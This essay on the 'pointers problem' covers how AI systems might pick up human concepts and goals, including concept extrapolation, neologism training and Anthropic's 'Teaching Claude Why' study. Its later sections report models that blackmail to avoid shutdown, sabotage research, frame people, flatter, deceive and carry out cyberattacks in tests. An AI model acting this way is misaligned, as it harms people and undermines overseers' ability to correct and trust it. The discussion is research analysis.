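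Suppose someone who refuses to harm any creature with a soul asks an AI system whether pigs have one. The system's model has no variable for souls, so the system answers no, and the person starts eating pork. But the model does have several rough counterparts to "soul", though no exact one. The person may have been worried mainly about whether pigs can suffer, which the model may well cover.

Wentworth wants a general method that finds what a concept corresponds to and detects when it corresponds to nothing. The method should find a match for "tree", because trees form the kind of repeating pattern that he and Lorell later defined precisely in their work on natural latents. It should find no match for "ghost", and a system using it could then at least avoid inventing a substitute. The method would be less helpful with "soul". A strict version would find no match, while a looser one might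 return the capacity to suffer, the capacity to reason or simply being alive, which give different answers about whether pigs have souls.

Demski argues that no outside method should make that choice, because how to repair a person's concepts depends on what the person wants. People have already valued things that turned out not to exist, and a system should learn which repairs they approve of. In the discussion of *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly suggests that the system should work out which concepts people have, adjust them in ways people would endorse on reflection, and then use the adjusted concepts. People can want more tables or more happiness even if neither appears in fundamental physics.

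Demski extends this from concepts to beliefs. If a system believes that the Moon is made of blue cheese, a person may reject its plans even when it has their goals exactly right. He therefore wants the system to start from the prior that people would endorse on reflection, which may differ a lot from what they now believe. Little is lost if the system's own model is better, because people with good reason to trust that model would want the system to use it, and a system reasoning from their prior would also conclude that it should. Wentworth found this persuasive and moved towards the view that a solution should specify when a person would defer to the system's model and how to translate between that model and the person's own.

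Relying on what people would endorse on reflection seems the best answer for souls, since the person who asked about pigs could learn about suffering and decide whether it was what they had cared about. But their decision might depend on who explained suffering to them and how. "What people would endorse on reflection" is also a human concept, so the system has to identify it before using it to repair the others, which is the same difficulty it has in finding the programmers.

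Another answer is to leave the person's model as it is. Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI alignment, proposes fitting each hypothesis about the world to a fixed model of what the user believes exists, so that the user's goal has a value under every hypothesis. This would keep the goal stable while the system learned new physics. But the fit could be strained, as with the giant computer made of classical atoms. And since nothing anyone observes depends on how ghosts feel, a world could fit a model with happy ghosts and one with miserable ghosts equally well.

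### Extrapolating a concept and asking when unsure

Armstrong treats the problem as one of degree. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, he describes cases ranging from a car in an unfamiliar colour to a revolution in physics. In each case, features that used to occur together no longer do, which he calls model splintering. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept to the new situation. Sometimes there is one obvious way to do this, as with the car, but sometimes there are several. For example, the old idea of temperature has at least two successors, the quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold.

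He illustrates this with pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". A system trained on these could learn to rely on either the faces or the words. When it encounters an unsmiling face with the word "happy", it should detect that the two features no longer match and produce both candidate interpretations instead of silently choosing one.

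The system also needs a way to know which candidate features to consider. Armstrong gives the example of pictures with two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a computer could use any of hundreds of curves and strokes. Unlabeled pictures can narrow the choice. If many of them show a zero above a one, the system learns that the upper and lower digits can vary separately, while the strokes within each digit mostly vary together.

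Armstrong accepts Yudkowsky's point that the signal itself always fits the training data best. If a system learns from videos of happy people, no concept fits better than "videos of happy people". But he believes "people who are actually happy" would be among the next-best candidates, far ahead of share prices or the motions of Jupiter's moons. If so, programmers could rule out candidates that concern only the signal and be left with roughly what they wanted. He says he hasn't proved this. It is plausible for strawberries, since any machine that can model the helper can probably also model the fruit.

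When several candidates remain, the system could ask people to choose, or look for plans that do fairly well on all of them. Armstrong suggests giving each candidate diminishing returns, for example by adding the logarithms of the scores. Suppose a machine can't tell whether its goal is real strawberries or button presses, and has two plans:

| | Strawberries | Button presses | Sum of scores | Sum of logarithms (base 2) |
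|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button itself, mostly | 1 | 100 | 101 | 6.6 |
| Bring strawberries to the helper | 40 | 40 | 80 | 10.6 |

Adding the scores favours pressing the button, while adding the logarithms favours bringing strawberries.

A system cannot compromise between candidate goals that are exact opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gives the example of "make my bank balance high" and "make it high until a certain date and low afterwards". Armstrong would ignore such reversals unless the person's behaviour suggested one, as people ignore "grue". This is sensible, but it relies on the system and the person agreeing about which changes are irrelevant.

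A system may misread a goal because it fails to ask about a difference that matters to people. Suppose a machine learns to build objects atom by atom and produces the mirror image of a diamond. It is still a diamond, and nobody would mind. The machine then makes a strawberry in which every molecule is the mirror image of the usual one. The strawberry might look perfect, but a person could digest very little of it. Both changes are mirror reflections, so the machine has no reason to ask about the strawberry and not the diamond unless it has already learned that people want strawberries for eating.

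## Do AI systems that already know our words still fail to take up our goals?

Large language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, which they could hardly do well without learning the concepts people write with. A model trained on enough recipes, for example, learns that people want strawberries for eating. A speaker may then be able to replace hundreds of labelled examples with one sentence.

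A yes-or-no label gives a listener at most one bit of information, while a word from a vocabulary of 30,000 can give almost 15. Words can also distinguish between concepts that fit the same examples. For example, a request for "a real strawberry, even if a plastic one would fool my colleague" rules out most of the other concepts that fitted the button presses.

For this to work, a model only has to know how people divide up the world, and it can divide the world differently itself. A model with a better theory of physics than ours could still know what we mean by "solid". It would also know what people believe about souls, just as it knows about vampires and unicorns.

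This account has limits even when applied only to understanding. Predicting text teaches a concept only as precisely as the text requires, so a model may have a vague version of a concept that people rarely write about carefully. What a model does with a sentence also depends on the rest of the prompt. A model that has only learned to predict text imitates whatever kind of writer the prompt suggests, and people can write prompts that exploit this. Still, for most everyday concepts, a sentence now identifies the right one with far less effort than pointing does.

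### An alien that understands happiness

Richard Ngo raised a similar point with Wentworth when they discussed the pointers problem. Ngo expected an advanced AI system to understand what he meant by his English words, and even what a more intelligent version of him would want them to refer to. He asked why that wouldn't solve the problem.

Wentworth replied that the system also has to do what he means. Suppose its training has taught it to get him to press a button as often as possible, and he promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The system may know exactly what he wants and still give him a design with a side effect he is unlikely to notice until after he has pressed the button.

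Ngo answered that this combined two problems. One is to find the variables in the system's model that correspond to a person's concepts, and a sentence is often enough for that. The other, which he called the motivation problem, is to make the system care about those variables. He imagined a long conversation with an alien about happiness. By the end, both sides agree on what the word refers to, but the alien still doesn't care whether people are happy. Ngo thought this was very different from the case of a child who believes in ghosts, where the word "ghosts" may refer to nothing.

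He added that if a pointer has to be enough to make the listener act, what counts as a pointer depends on the listener. He described four aliens, and Wentworth explained what could go wrong with each:

| How people can influence the alien | What would serve as a pointer | How the pointer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| It obeys any command it understands | A precise sentence | The sentence omits something the alien wouldn't guess |
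| Rewards change its behaviour | A few labelled examples | The examples also reward something else |
| Only brain surgery gives it human values | A particular cluster of neurons | The cluster matches the concept only in some situations |
| Only selective breeding over millennia works | A thousand years of supervision | As with rewards, but the alien's existing ideas help less |

Ngo concluded that such a pointer was more like a whole plan for alignment. Wentworth said he meant something narrower, a specification good enough to use for someone who already knew how to make a system follow one.

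Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Wentworth and Ngo both accept that understanding a concept doesn't make a system care about it. Ngo treats making the alien care about happiness, once a good specification exists, as a separate problem, and so does Wentworth under his narrower definition. They differ over how much of the earlier work to call "the pointers problem".

They also differ over whether a sentence the system understands is already a usable specification. A complete sentence is enough for the obedient alien. For the alien that responds to rewards, somebody has to turn the sentence into labelled examples, and even if it understood "happiness" perfectly, it could then learn to produce whatever the labellers mistake for happiness. Wentworth is right that a shared language doesn't remove this difficulty, though it helps somewhat, because a system that understands the sentence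 could do some of the labelling.

Another participant doubted that the system would understand the sentence. To an advanced system, "fusion power generator" might mean the most efficient way to fuse atoms, whereas a person's concept includes safety precautions. The participant compared this to how the meaning of "gravity" changes from one physical theory to the next, much as "planet" changed between Ptolemy and Copernicus. This worry is weaker for a model that learned the phrase from people, since people write a great deal about reactor safety. It could return if a system developed its own physics and kept using our words for it.

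Another objection was that human rewards seem to fall short of Wentworth's standard. Evolution gave people fairly crude rewards, such as the taste of sugar, yet many people grow up to care about justice. Wentworth replied that designers still need to know which values they want the finished system to have. That is true, but it leaves open whether the training signal has to match those values closely.

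Real language models resemble several of the aliens at once, because people give them commands, train them with rewards and sometimes alter their internal activity directly.

### Teaching a model a new word

A speaker who has no word for a concept can sometimes give the model a new word for it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with a small version of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google.

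A language model turns each token, which is a word or part of a word, into an embedding. The researchers added a token that the model had never seen and gave it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate". They then took ordinary questions and added a request for an answer of the new kind, in the form "Give me a ___ answer". Each question came with an example answer that showed the concept and another that showed the model's usual behaviour. Training adjusted only the new embedding, e, to minimise:

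average over all examples of L(question with the new word, example answer, usual answer)

The loss L is small when the model assigns the example answer a much higher probability than the usual one, and a higher probability than it did before training. Every other number in the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the new word.

For each of seven simple concepts, the researchers trained a word on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 new questions. They measured how far it moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the example answers:

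share of gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score)

For instance, the model's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the example one-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, so answers using it averaged about two sentences.

| Concept | New word | Model's description of the word | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
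| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The second column of percentages shows how well the model could explain its new words. Hewitt and colleagues asked it a dozen open questions about each word, had a stronger model condense the replies into an instruction, and used that instruction in place of the word. On average, the instructions closed 83% of the gap, compared with 92% for the words. The model had never seen a description of any of the words, yet it explained the one for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

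Some of the model's explanations were poor. The embedding of the word for frequent use of "like" started as that of "single", and the model gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as synonyms for the word. None of these synonyms closed more than 5% of the gap. The model seems to have been describing the embedding's starting point rather than what it had come to do.

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, its list included a strange one, "lack". They then asked it for "a lack answer" to various questions, and its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a lack answer on how to make tiramisu, it named three ingredients and added "Repeat." The same request cut the median response from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never been taught the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call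 "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works as a word for brevity in both models but not among people.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Both models come from Google, so they may have learned from similar data. The test compared the request with no request at all, and any odd request might make a model answer briefly. "Lack" closed about 65% of the gap, but "text", another of the model's synonyms, closed 60%. However, "record" had no effect, so not every noun works. People might also do better with "lack" than the researchers assume, since anyone who heard the request could guess that the answer should leave something out.

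New words were most useful for a concept that is hard to put into English. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt.

These results concern concepts that the model could already act on in some form. Because only one embedding changes, the new word can only select behaviour that the rest of the model can already produce, much as pointing at a drink selects one of the barman's existing categories. A listener that lacked the concept altogether would need more than a new word to learn it.

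A new word has little advantage where ordinary words exist. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained one new word for answers of under 50 words and another for answers suited to schoolchildren. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and a plain English instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the new word closed 69.2% of the gap and the instruction closed 85.7%. Using both new words together closed only 23.4% of that gap.

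Park and colleagues also compared new words with fine-tuning, which changes how the model behaves on every question. Their fine-tuning trained 3.4 million numbers, compared with 4,096 for a new word, but closed only 60.3% of the gap for children's answers. For short answers, the fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, which made its average answer longer than the original model's. Measured by median length, it closed 86.9% of the gap. Park and colleagues did not look for the best fine-tuning settings, so this is weak evidence that new words are better in general. The results do show that a tiny change can convey a concept fairly well when the listener already understands most of it.

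### Testing whether a person has learned a machine's concept

A person can also learn from a model. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose testing this by prediction. Suppose a model scores answers as good or bad, and a person wants to learn what it counts as good. After discussing examples with the model, the person comes to think that it scores flowery language as good. The person then predicts how the model will score new answers, and the test measures how often those predictions are correct.

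Someone who guesses at random has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more out of 20 right, so even a short test can distinguish learning from luck. Such a test would also measure understanding of a concept more directly than the AlphaZero experiment, in which the grandmasters only had to find good moves. Kim and colleagues suggest asking a player whether a concept applies to a new position. If nobody can get the model's answer directly, they would instead use results such as whether the player's rating improves.

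A high score would show agreement on new cases, but only of the kinds tested. If flowery answers also tend to be long, a person who believes that the model favors long answers will score well too, so the test would need some short flowery answers and some long plain ones. Kim and colleagues have proposed the test but not run it. They warn that models, like people, often don't know why they behave as they do, and that a deceptive model could mislead the learner.

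### Training on cases and training on reasons

None of these methods gives a model a goal. A model with a word for flattery flatters people who use the word and treats everyone else as before. A goal has to guide behaviour even when nobody mentions it, including in situations the trainers did not foresee. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes an essay by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that calls this kind of generalisation the fundamental challenge of AI alignment.

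Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that its own and other companies' models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

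| Further training | Tokens of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct and reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because every training example showed an assistant resisting a temptation very similar to those in the tests. To get the third row, Kutasov and colleagues told the model to think about its values while it wrote the training examples, then deleted that instruction before training on them. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the third row's set it also explained why.

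A likely reason for the difference is that a good action fits many rules. An assistant that declines to sabotage a rival system might be following "don't sabotage", "don't break this company's policy" or "don't take an opportunity that looks like a test". More examples of the same kind would not separate these rules, but an explanation can specify the right one. The most successful instruction also included directions to be transparent and leave final decisions to people, though, so the answers may have differed in more than their reasons. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with equal numbers of examples.

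In the last row, a person faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. These examples are much less like the tests, but training on them worked as well as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, using one twenty-eighth as much text. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

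The advice depended on a model's understanding of ordinary English. Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should behave and why. After drafting each piece of advice, Claude reread the relevant part of the constitution and revised the advice to fit. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. So a written statement of values can help train a model if a system that understands the statement prepares the training examples. This supports Ngo's optimism about language, although changing the behaviour took training, not just a sentence.

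### Knowing a norm and following it

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behaved admirably. The stories were not about blackmail, but training on a large enough collection reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. Knowing the norms may lead a model to follow them, or models with more of this training may just have improved at both.

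Other results suggest that a model can learn norms as facts about somebody else. After this training, models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. It may have learned how Claude ought to behave without applying this to the character it was playing.

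In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that a newer Claude model frequently carried out cyberattacks in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Ngo's alien would behave this way if it understood harm and did not care about it. But a system that cares to some extent might also behave this way if it reaches a different conclusion about who is at risk while working on a task, since a long technical task may not draw attention to the harm as a direct question does. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask the model the question mid-task and see whether it stops.

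Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) gave a gloomier judgement on behalf of another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases alone generalised poorly, and their successes come from a limited set of tests, mostly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Lindsey was writing about more capable models, after incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computers. Together, the two accounts suggest that training on reasons transfers better than training on cases, but not reliably enough to assume that a model has taken up the intended goal.

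Some repairs transfer well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, all these problems already had public tests, so the agents could see at once whether a method helped. Trainers have no such test for situations nobody has thought of, where a system with a slightly different goal would be hardest to notice.
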